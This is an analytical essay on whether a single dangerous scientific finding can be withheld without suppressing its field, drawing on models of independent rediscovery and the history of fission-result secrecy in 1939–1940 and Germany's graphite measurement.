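# Can One Dangerous Finding Be Hidden Without Suppressing Its Whole Scientific Field?

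## What does it mean to hide one finding and leave its field open?

Scientists publish their results so that others can check them and build on them, and the credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes first. Occasionally a result would also help someone do serious harm. Suppose a physics laboratory has measured a number that a bomb-maker would need, while other laboratories publish on the same subject every month. The laboratory could publish the number with its other results. It could press the government to close the whole field. Or it could withhold only that number, keep publishing the rest, and hope that nobody else measures it soon.

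A finding worth hiding can be as small as a single number. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè on the making of the atomic bomb. Segrè said that if a handful of nuclear cross sections had been half or double their actual size, all the committees and plans would have gone to waste. (A cross section expresses how likely a nucleus is to react with an incoming particle.) Segrè was making a point about luck, but a rival who lacks those values cannot tell whether a bomb project is worth starting, which is a reason to guard them.

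A *dangerous finding* is a measurement, method or insight whose spread would make serious harm easier. *Selective secrecy* means withholding one finding while researchers publish the rest of the field's work as usual. *Field-wide secrecy* means restricting publication or research across a whole subject. There are also halfway arrangements. In *prepublication review*, a scientist shows a paper to a committee or agency, which may ask for changes or a delay before publication. Under *managed access*, the paper is published, but only vetted applicants get its sensitive data.

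The main argument for selective secrecy is that keeping a whole field secret slows its progress. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, thought the Department of Defense would benefit from classifying perhaps 90 per cent less scientific and technical information. Its members noted that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after officials released wartime research in 1946, and that reactor research sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. They also doubted that the transistor would have developed as well in secret. These examples don't prove that openness caused the progress, since both fields might have grown quickly anyway. The panel did understand weapons, though, as its members included Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb.

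### What a laboratory can keep back

The simplest thing to withhold is a measured value, as American physicists did in 1940 with a measurement on carbon. A laboratory can also publish what it achieved but keep the method secret, which is roughly what Google did with certain quantum circuits. It can go further and hide that a result exists, so that outsiders do not know there is anything to look for. More unusually, a design can be fully public while the reason for it is secret, as with a cipher that anyone can run but whose designers never explained why they chose its constants.

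How a laboratory hides a finding affects what outsiders still have to work from. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible is enough to help an imitator.

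An *attention hazard* can arise even when every relevant fact is already published. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of avenues to search, and experts who visibly worry about one of them shorten that search. A laboratory that withholds its number, and lets people notice, has therefore reduced a data hazard but may have created an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires this way, because an adversary infers that the hidden idea must be valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogued these risks without trying to estimate how common or how large they are, so we cannot tell from his warning alone whether a particular silence will do more harm than good.

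The reason behind a public design is probably the hardest thing to keep secret. Outsiders have the design and can study it for as long as they like, and a choice that looks odd without an explanation makes them curious.

### How outsiders come by a secret

Someone who knows a hidden finding may leak it, or a spy may steal it. Outsiders may infer it by putting together what the field has published or by noticing what it has stopped publishing. They may also reach it through their own research, which is called *independent rediscovery*. The *lifetime of a secret* is the time from the discovery until outsiders have it by any of these routes.

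Selective secrecy is especially vulnerable to inference and rediscovery, because researchers in the field keep publishing papers that make both easier. Closing the field reduces that risk but does much less to prevent theft. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that the Soviet Union learned of America's wartime nuclear work very quickly, even though it was very highly classified. It also noted that Britain and China soon had hydrogen weapons of their own, although both superpowers had spent heavily on guarding theirs. The members guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. They added that the biggest secrets of all, such as the fact that atomic bombs are possible, had always got out.

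That last remark is about whether something exists. The same panel thought that secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and that classifying basic research gained little. A measured value doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is basic research but can be as specific as a detail in a production drawing.

How well hiding a finding works also depends on who it is hidden from. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it, which they call counterfactual possession. If so, withholding the finding does little to reduce the danger. They argue that publication most helps people of middling ability, who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to make it themselves. Withholding should therefore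 work best against this group and worst against a rival state with first-rate laboratories.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers deciding whether to publish to ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. They would disregard the argument that restraint is pointless when another group is about to publish the same thing. This seems right as a principle, since otherwise every group could excuse publishing by pointing to another. But it does not help a laboratory whose competitors have not agreed to hold back. In practice, that laboratory has to consider how soon one of them will make the same finding.

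### How often do others find the same thing?

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that other scientists would nearly always reach the same finding independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the historical record holds thousands of cases of scientists independently making similar discoveries. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Merton's explanation was that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem.

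Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 of these "multiples" in detail. Merton (1970) reports in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* that 92 per cent of the 36 from before 1700 led to a serious fight over who was first, compared with 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggests that as more people worked in each speciality, scientists came to expect others to reach the same results, so they were less inclined to suspect theft when they saw their own result under another name.

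*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes a 1961 paper in which he argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, and that the ones made only once need explaining. Henry Cavendish's case is the closest to that of a withheld finding, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again.

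But a list of discoveries made more than once shows only that rediscovery happens, not how often, because nobody compiles the discoveries that no second person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole population of projects, and the rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests about 2.5 per cent over a project's full life. The data are better in structural biology, where researchers deposit each finished protein model in a shared archive before publication. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses those deposits to study races for priority, and by Clancy's account, more than one team was independently working on about 2.9 per cent of proteins.

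Clancy calculates that if the chance of anyone else publishing an idea stays at 2 or 3 per cent a year, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of going unpublished for twenty years. Two historical cases offer some support. During the First World War, when journals reached the other side late or not at all, scientists on each side came to write about increasingly different subjects. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know the answer to a problem over some twenty years. After the Cold War he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

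A dangerous finding is harder to keep secret than this suggests, because it is seldom a typical one. Clancy also found that ideas attract far more searchers when people can see they will be important. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody rediscovers a finding for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy assumed the 10 per cent figure rather than measuring it, but there is good evidence that visibly important findings are more likely to be rediscovered. The safest secrets would be findings whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, which rules out a number that bomb-makers already know they need.

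Merton himself wrote that if the number of scientists working on a problem falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. This is the most important caveat for secrecy. Historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others were trying, so nobody can say how many scientists, of what competence, must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely.

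### A simple model of rediscovery

The more groups that could find the result, the shorter the secret's expected lifetime. Suppose that *n* groups could find it and that each has the same small chance *r* of doing so in any year, regardless of what the others do or how long it has already tried. The probability that one group fails for *T* years is exp(−*rT*), so the probability that they all fail, and the secret survives, is that figure to the power *n*, or exp(−*nrT*). Integrating this survival probability over all future time gives the expected lifetime, 1/(*nr*).

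In an invented example with 5 groups, each with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending the secrecy, *nr* is 0.25. The secret's expected lifetime is 4 years, and its chance of lasting two years is 61 per cent. Half of all such secrets would end within 2 years and 9 months, which is shorter than the mean because a few last much longer.

If the laboratory announces that it has found something important but doesn't say what, and the news brings the number of groups to 50, the secret's expected lifetime drops to about 5 months and its chance of lasting two years to under 1 per cent. The real figures may be better, or worse if knowing that an answer exists also raises each group's chance of finding it. Some research supports the expectation that the news would attract more groups. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model how scientists choose projects and conclude that the projects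 with the highest potential draw the most entrants. In the protein data, Clancy reports, the most popular cluster drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one.

By the same formula, the task force's guess of an average lifetime of five years implies a loss rate of 20 per cent a year from all causes. The chance that the secret is gone within the first year is then 18 per cent, which is high enough that anyone with a vital secret would want a plan for losing it.

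The model assumes that groups work independently, but real groups read the same journals, and one open paper can bring all of them closer to a finding in the same month. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Is Science Inevitable?*, using 12,564 highly cited papers from a database of over 40 million. They counted the papers that had displaced the same earlier work. If discoveries were independent, these counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large clusters are extremely rare. They found a long tail instead, both in these papers and in Merton's own 264 cases. Their criterion is loose, since it treats Alonzo Church and Alan Turing as having made the same discovery because both displaced the same paper by Kurt Gödel. Even so, the result suggests that some findings have many discoverers while others have very few.

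Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all secrets face a 45 per cent yearly rate of loss and half face 5 per cent. The average rate is still 25 per cent, but the expected lifetime is about 11 years, instead of the 4 years it would be if every secret faced the average rate. The longer figure is not reassuring, because it averages secrets that last about two years with secrets that last about twenty, and a laboratory may not know which kind it has.

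Rivals also differ in skill. Merton described a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable array of lesser scientists, so one exceptional rival may matter more than a dozen ordinary laboratories. A secret can also be stolen, which requires no research. Adding a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft to the first example cuts the secret's expected lifetime from 4 years to just under 3. With the same chance of theft, even a laboratory with no scientific rivals would lose its secret after ten years on average.

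### How long is long enough?

Whether a secret lasts long enough depends on how long it is needed. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair automatically, so a few months of secrecy is ample. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the master-keyed systems, so a few months of secrecy would have helped very little. Sometimes the danger passes without any defence, because a war ends or the vulnerable equipment goes out of use.

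Secrecy can also harm the field itself. The Defense Science Board's task force heard that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to recruit the ablest people, and one member predicted that American weapons research would sink to near mediocrity within a decade or so if the trend continued. Selective secrecy is supposed to avoid that kind of harm. Any attempt at it should therefore be judged by whether the secret lasted until a defence was ready or the danger had passed, and whether the field kept working in the meantime. Keeping a secret for longer, even for thirty years instead of three months, doesn't guarantee success by either measure.

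## Why did physicists fail to withhold fission results in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

In December 1938 two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when it absorbs a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in nuclei. This process, nuclear fission, releases a lot of energy for a single nucleus, but it is useful or dangerous only if one split sets off others. That could happen if the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which may split more nuclei, releasing more neutrons in a *chain reaction*.

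Whether the reaction keeps going depends largely on how many neutrons each fission releases. Suppose it releases ν neutrons, and a fraction *f* of them split another nucleus while the rest escape or get absorbed. Each fission then causes ν*f* more, and the reaction grows only if ν*f* is greater than 1. More than half of the neutrons must cause another fission if ν is 2, but 29 per cent is enough if ν is 3.5. At the start of 1939 nobody knew ν, and a laboratory that measured it could judge much better whether a reactor or a bomb was worth attempting.

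### Szilard's first proposal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before fission was discovered, when he was a refugee from the Nazis in England. He patented his idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed an agreement to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, under which physicists would share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what Szilard did from the physicists' letters and from interviews.

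Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable (rightly, for the mechanisms he then had in mind), suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and thought secrecy had no place in science. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, defends the sceptics because the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed. He thinks Szilard mainly wanted to get the authorities interested. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He heard about fission early in January and reinstated the patent before the end of the month.

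### Fermi's answer and the letter to Paris

Szilard, now in America, wanted to reach the two physicists he thought most likely to look for neutrons from fission: Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. But while Szilard was in bed with a bad cold, he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi discussed chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the subject ought to be secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" He thought there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In Szilard's view, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing the danger down, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions.

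On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that neutrons from uranium might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication. But he said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable in some weeks, and he did not ask Joliot to hold anything back. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on uranium, and said nothing about secrecy. Weart thinks this gave the French every reason to expect Fermi to publish first. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

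At Columbia, Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's group found them by another method. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

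Fermi and Szilard then learned of the French note. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the French had shown only that fission releases neutrons, not how many. He also argued that if the Columbia group withheld its results, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because otherwise the group would see his results without him seeing theirs. This seems optimistic, since Joliot would have received the credit in the meantime. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

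### The March telegram

On 31 March, without waiting for Pegram, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and close friend of Halban's, cabled Halban a proposal. Physicists would send papers on fission neutrons to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark so that work there could continue.

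Weisskopf sent the same proposal to Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist. Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge, warning that American scientists might lose out if they kept quiet while others published. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to join and drafted instructions for his institute. In Washington, Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution promised to withhold future papers. The organisers also brought in John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put the organisers in touch with anyone else who took up the subject.

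All this took about a week, and the main laboratory still missing was Joliot's.

### Why the French declined

The French cabled back around 5 April that they had received Szilard's letter but not the promised cable, and that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had already told the press in February about work by Richard Roberts, a physicist in Tuve's group. But Roberts had made a different discovery. He had detected a few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, from the radioactivity of the fragments, and these cannot sustain a chain reaction. In March Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's, so it looked to the French as though the Americans were already publishing the secret. Szilard explained the difference at once. Joliot replied that he had studied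 the question and thought it best to publish now.

Weart lists several other reasons that members of the French team later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If the team withheld its results and others published, it would lose priority, and with it perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, which the French thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. And they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of physics at Columbia backed it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive.

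At the time, Joliot gave Szilard a narrower explanation. In a letter of 19 April, he said his only reason was that journals and newspapers had already explained how fission could release energy. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it would be effective only if it included every laboratory capable of working on the question. It's hard to know which version to trust. If Joliot was worried about priority and funding, he might well not have told a competitor, but memories recorded decades later are also unreliable.

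Joliot's condition was reasonable whatever his motives. If ten laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and decide independently, the chance that all ten will is 35 per cent. In practice they don't decide independently, because a laboratory that expects others to publish has less reason to wait. Fermi had wanted to publish as soon as he heard about the French note, and the French wanted to publish partly because they thought the Americans had already done so.

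Pegram also decided in favour of publication, partly because Rabi had wrongly concluded that the Columbia results were already circulating. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, at the University of Illinois, knew about them, but Szilard had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. One had been due on 1 April, according to a card from the journal's publications manager in Szilard's correspondence with Tate and Mitchell, so the campaign had delayed it by two weeks.

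### What the French number set off

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, so the French figure made a chain reaction look more feasible than it was.

Officials in Germany and Britain acted within days, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). In Germany, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. The Göttingen physicist Georg Joos alerted the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April. Those present decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and the chairman banned exports of its compounds. By the summer the German army had an office for nuclear research. In Britain, the physicist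 George Thomson raised the alarm, and on 26 April the minister responsible for coordinating defence asked colleagues to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

The publication of Joliot's figure on 22 April 1939 seems to have prompted action that the general idea had not. Newspapers had been speculating about atomic explosions since the winter, and *Nature* had reported the neutrons themselves in March, but the German letters and the British request for uranium came only after the figure appeared. MIRI goes further and says that the publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. That seems too strong for Britain, where, by Badash and colleagues' account, researchers nearly abandoned uranium in the autumn and revived the work in 1940 because of a quite different calculation. Joliot's silence would not have kept the figure secret for long either. Ernest Lawrence had written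 in February that his Berkeley laboratory wanted to find out whether fission releases neutrons, and German physicists could investigate for themselves.

Szilard did not give up, and in July he told Joliot that the "really dangerous questions" had not yet come up and that it might later be possible to stop certain types of publication, as "a sort of second line of defense".

### Holding papers back one at a time

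When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its physicists mostly kept publishing. Over the following months Szilard tried to stop individual papers, beginning with his own.

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations showing a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor made of uranium and carbon would work. He asked the journal not to print the paper until he released it, and the publications manager kept the manuscript in her office. Weart rightly treats this as self-censorship, but Szilard also meant it to put pressure on the government. The government's small uranium committee, set up in 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, had done very little. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he planned to publish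 unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In March Albert Einstein warned, in a letter that reached President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless someone held it up.

Szilard also wanted Briggs's committee to organise secrecy. He pointed out that physicists without a reputation make a real sacrifice by not publishing, and suggested a special fund to compensate them. At a meeting on 27 April an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves, and the government offered nothing more. In May, though, Szilard told Tate that Briggs had asked him, on the committee's behalf, to keep delaying his reactor papers. He added that Tate would probably soon receive more papers of this kind, some from authors who had not asked for a delay.

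The second paper was Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Anderson worked with Fermi, and his thesis was already in proof when Szilard persuaded him in late April to hold it back.

Fermi was harder to persuade. He and Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had allowed publication the year before, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. German physicists later got this value wrong, and historians still argue about the consequences.

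At the end of May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. According to Weart, Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

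In each case, someone who understood the danger had written the paper or seen it in time. This did not happen with a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. They had observed neptunium, the element formed in the first step of the process Turner had predicted, but had not connected their work on elements heavier than uranium with fission. Tate had known about Szilard's campaign for over a year, but his journal still printed the letter. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

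### Breit's committee

The Berkeley letter suggests that the 1939 campaign was not as close to success as Weart claims. Even with Joliot's agreement, the plan would have had no reliable way to stop a paper whose authors did not know it was sensitive.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and Szilard and Wigner had talked to him at length about secrecy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history of the bomb project, Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940 at a meeting of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm. The Council set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit. In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit said he had described its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning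 uranium. He also said that Szilard was left out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

Breit began writing to journal editors around the start of June, on his own initiative. Editors sent him a copy of any fission paper they were unsure about. He posted it to the other committee members, collected their opinions and told the editor whether to print it. The committee passed some papers as harmless and withheld others, which it circulated only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

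The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research. No law or government order required it. The government had no part in starting the system, but Weart's statement that it took no part at all is too strong, because Briggs, a government official, was a member of the subcommittee.

### What had changed

War was an obvious reason for the change, but fear of Germany cannot have been the only one. While German troops were overrunning France, Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any procedure for withholding results, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Yet more than half a year after the war began, Fermi was still calling secrecy absurd and Berkeley was still publishing.

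The war had also made it easier to withhold results. In 1939 Szilard needed laboratories in four countries to agree, and one refusal was enough to stop him. By June 1940 the British and French had stopped publishing, so an agreement among American journals could keep most of the remaining results out of print. Soviet physicists were still free to publish.

Tate's journal was a natural place to stop papers in 1939 too. In 1940 Breit added reviewers who could recognise a dangerous paper when its authors did not, and a routine that did not depend on Szilard hearing about the paper first. The request also now came from a body that physicists respected, which probably made the promise of credit more believable. The March 1939 telegram had also offered to protect priority, but the French had only the word of a few émigrés that others would keep the bargain.

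Hiding a few findings meant checking a whole subject. Breit's committee could be selective in what it withheld only because it could review all American fission papers. The workload was small enough to handle by post. The withheld nuclear papers that Tate gathered for publication in 1946 came to 18 letters and articles.

Smyth calls the arrangement very successful, and it was still nominally in force in June 1945. But he notes that most American physicists were soon doing war work, and that papers almost stopped reaching the committee. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. Voluntary review was therefore seriously tested for only a fairly short time, after which there was much less open research that could reveal a secret.

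### Whether the authors got their credit

Tate consulted the authors on his list early in 1946, found them in favour of publishing, and printed many of the papers that April, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They included the first report of plutonium, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), which appeared with a note that the journal had received it on 28 January 1941 and that its authors had voluntarily withheld it. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for their work on elements heavier than uranium.

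Szilard had more trouble publishing his reactor paper. In July 1946 the journal's editors objected to the revised version and offered to print the original instead. By August the Army had asked him not to publish the paper for the time being, mentioning objections from the Patent Office that he said he did not understand.

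## Did the withheld fission results slow other countries?

Germany began organised work on uranium in the spring of 1939 and ended the war without a working reactor. The best-known argument that American secrecy contributed to this failure concerns Fermi and Anderson's measurement on carbon, one of the results that American physicists withheld in 1940. If the argument is right, withholding that one number slowed Germany's weapons programme.

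### Why carbon mattered

A neutron leaves a splitting nucleus at high speed. In natural uranium it will most likely hit uranium-238, the isotope, or variety of the element, that makes up more than 99 per cent of the total. Uranium-238 seldom splits, and it readily absorbs neutrons at certain intermediate speeds. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split the rare isotope, uranium-235. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down through repeated collisions.

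A good moderator has light nuclei and absorbs hardly any neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The main candidates were heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon. Heavy water was very scarce, but industry already made graphite by the ton.

Whether graphite would work depended on carbon's absorption cross section, a measure of how likely its nuclei are to absorb a neutron. By modern values, a slow neutron in pure carbon bounces off about 1,560 nuclei, on average, before one absorbs it. In the graphite that German physicists tested, the average was about 640.

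### The German measurement

Weart wrote in 1976 that if the Americans had published their value for carbon's neutron absorption, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a lot of neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, gave a similar account in a 1967 interview. He blamed Walther Bothe, who had made the measurement in Heidelberg, and said air between Bothe's graphite blocks had spoiled it.

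Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tested this story by rereading the wartime reports and simulating Bothe's experiment with modern nuclear data. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen had packed bricks of Siemens graphite, probably the purest that German industry made in quantity, into a sphere with a neutron source. They measured the diffusion length *L*, which expresses how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. The absorption cross section then follows from

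σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²),

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which expresses how readily neutrons bounce off carbon.

A diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave a neutron absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for about 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the remaining 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, to the carbon itself.

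The formula depends on the value of σₛ. Bothe used 4 barns, from a 1935 measurement at Columbia on which Fermi also relied. The modern figure is 4.93 barns, which lowers the absorption of Bothe's graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns. Park and colleagues then simulated a sphere of pure carbon with the traces of boron and cadmium that Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, had found in Siemens graphite, and again got 7.7 millibarns. They calculated that 1 per cent of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, so Heisenberg's explanation cannot be right.

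Bothe had therefore measured his graphite fairly well, but he blamed carbon for neutrons that boron had absorbed. The mistake was understandable, because a colleague had looked for boron in graphite of this type and found none, and Bothe expected any boron to remain in the ash. Much of it escaped during burning. Fermi ran into the same puzzle in New York that month, when his ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as a manufacturer's boron analysis implied. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist thought the loss would be small.

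Park and colleagues give these values for pure carbon:

| Who | When | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg, from theory | 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, Columbia | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, Heidelberg | January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Fermi's colleagues, Chicago | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Bothe, revised | 1944 | 6.4 |
| Park and colleagues, simulation | 2025 | 3.15 |

Columbia's secret absorption figure of 3.0 is very close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it "almost certainly by mistake". He had used commercial graphite, which must have contained impurities that raised the absorption, and errors in his method happened to offset this by making the absorption look smaller than it was. When the Americans repeated the measurement two years later, their result was less accurate.

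### What the American value would have added

Heisenberg had already guessed the same figure, and Bothe ran his experiment to check it. Still, a published measurement from Fermi's laboratory would have carried more weight than a theoretical estimate. Bothe would have had to explain why his carbon absorbed two and a half times as many neutrons as Fermi's, and impurities were the obvious explanation.

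German physicists had that explanation within three months anyway. Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, but Bothe apparently never learned of his results directly. The Army Ordnance Office, which ran the project, sent reports only to those it thought needed them. In early 1940 it had ordered scientists to keep results secret even from one another, according to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known about Hanle's boron and used the better scattering value he adopted in 1944, he would have got 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the figure the Americans used to build their reactor. German secrecy may have kept Bothe from the answer as much as American secrecy did.

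The people who had the value still did not know whether a chain reaction would work. In August 1940, Pegram wrote in a memorandum quoted by Smyth that the spring's experiments had left the chain reaction "not definitely proven", though still further from being disproven. In the autumn of 1941, Fermi reported that each neutron in his arrangement of graphite and uranium would produce only about 0.87 new ones. Nobody was certain that purer materials and a better layout would raise the figure above 1.

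The Americans achieved a chain reaction in 1942 with much purer graphite. Its purity came largely from its raw material, an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had no comparable coke. Its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. In February 1942 the German Army's reviewers acknowledged that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but they still rejected carbon because they thought it "practically impossible" to make it any purer. Park and colleagues conclude that this decision was rational, given Germany's shortages and wartime priorities. If so, Fermi's measurement alone would probably not have changed it.

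Popp and de Klerk disagree with Park and colleagues about the graphite, calling the decision against carbon "not scientifically compelling" and saying it delayed any demonstration of a chain reaction by two years. They cite letters from 1947 in which Siemens told Heisenberg that it could have supplied purer graphite. Park and colleagues suspect that the Siemens manager had in mind a treatment that removes other impurities but not boron. Both sides also cite what seems to be the same 1980 analysis of a reactor built with Bothe's graphite. Popp and de Klerk conclude from it that more graphite would have solved the problem, but Park and colleagues reply that the reactor would have been impractically large.

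Popp and de Klerk argue that Germany dropped carbon because its scientists, and even the Army Ordnance Office, avoided progress so as not to interest the regime in a bomb. If so, publishing Fermi's number would have made dropping carbon more awkward, but would not have given anyone the will to succeed. Their explanation is doubtful, however. Schäfer (2013), in *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft*, treats the story of reluctant German physicists as one that they worked out in British captivity in August 1945, after hearing about Hiroshima.

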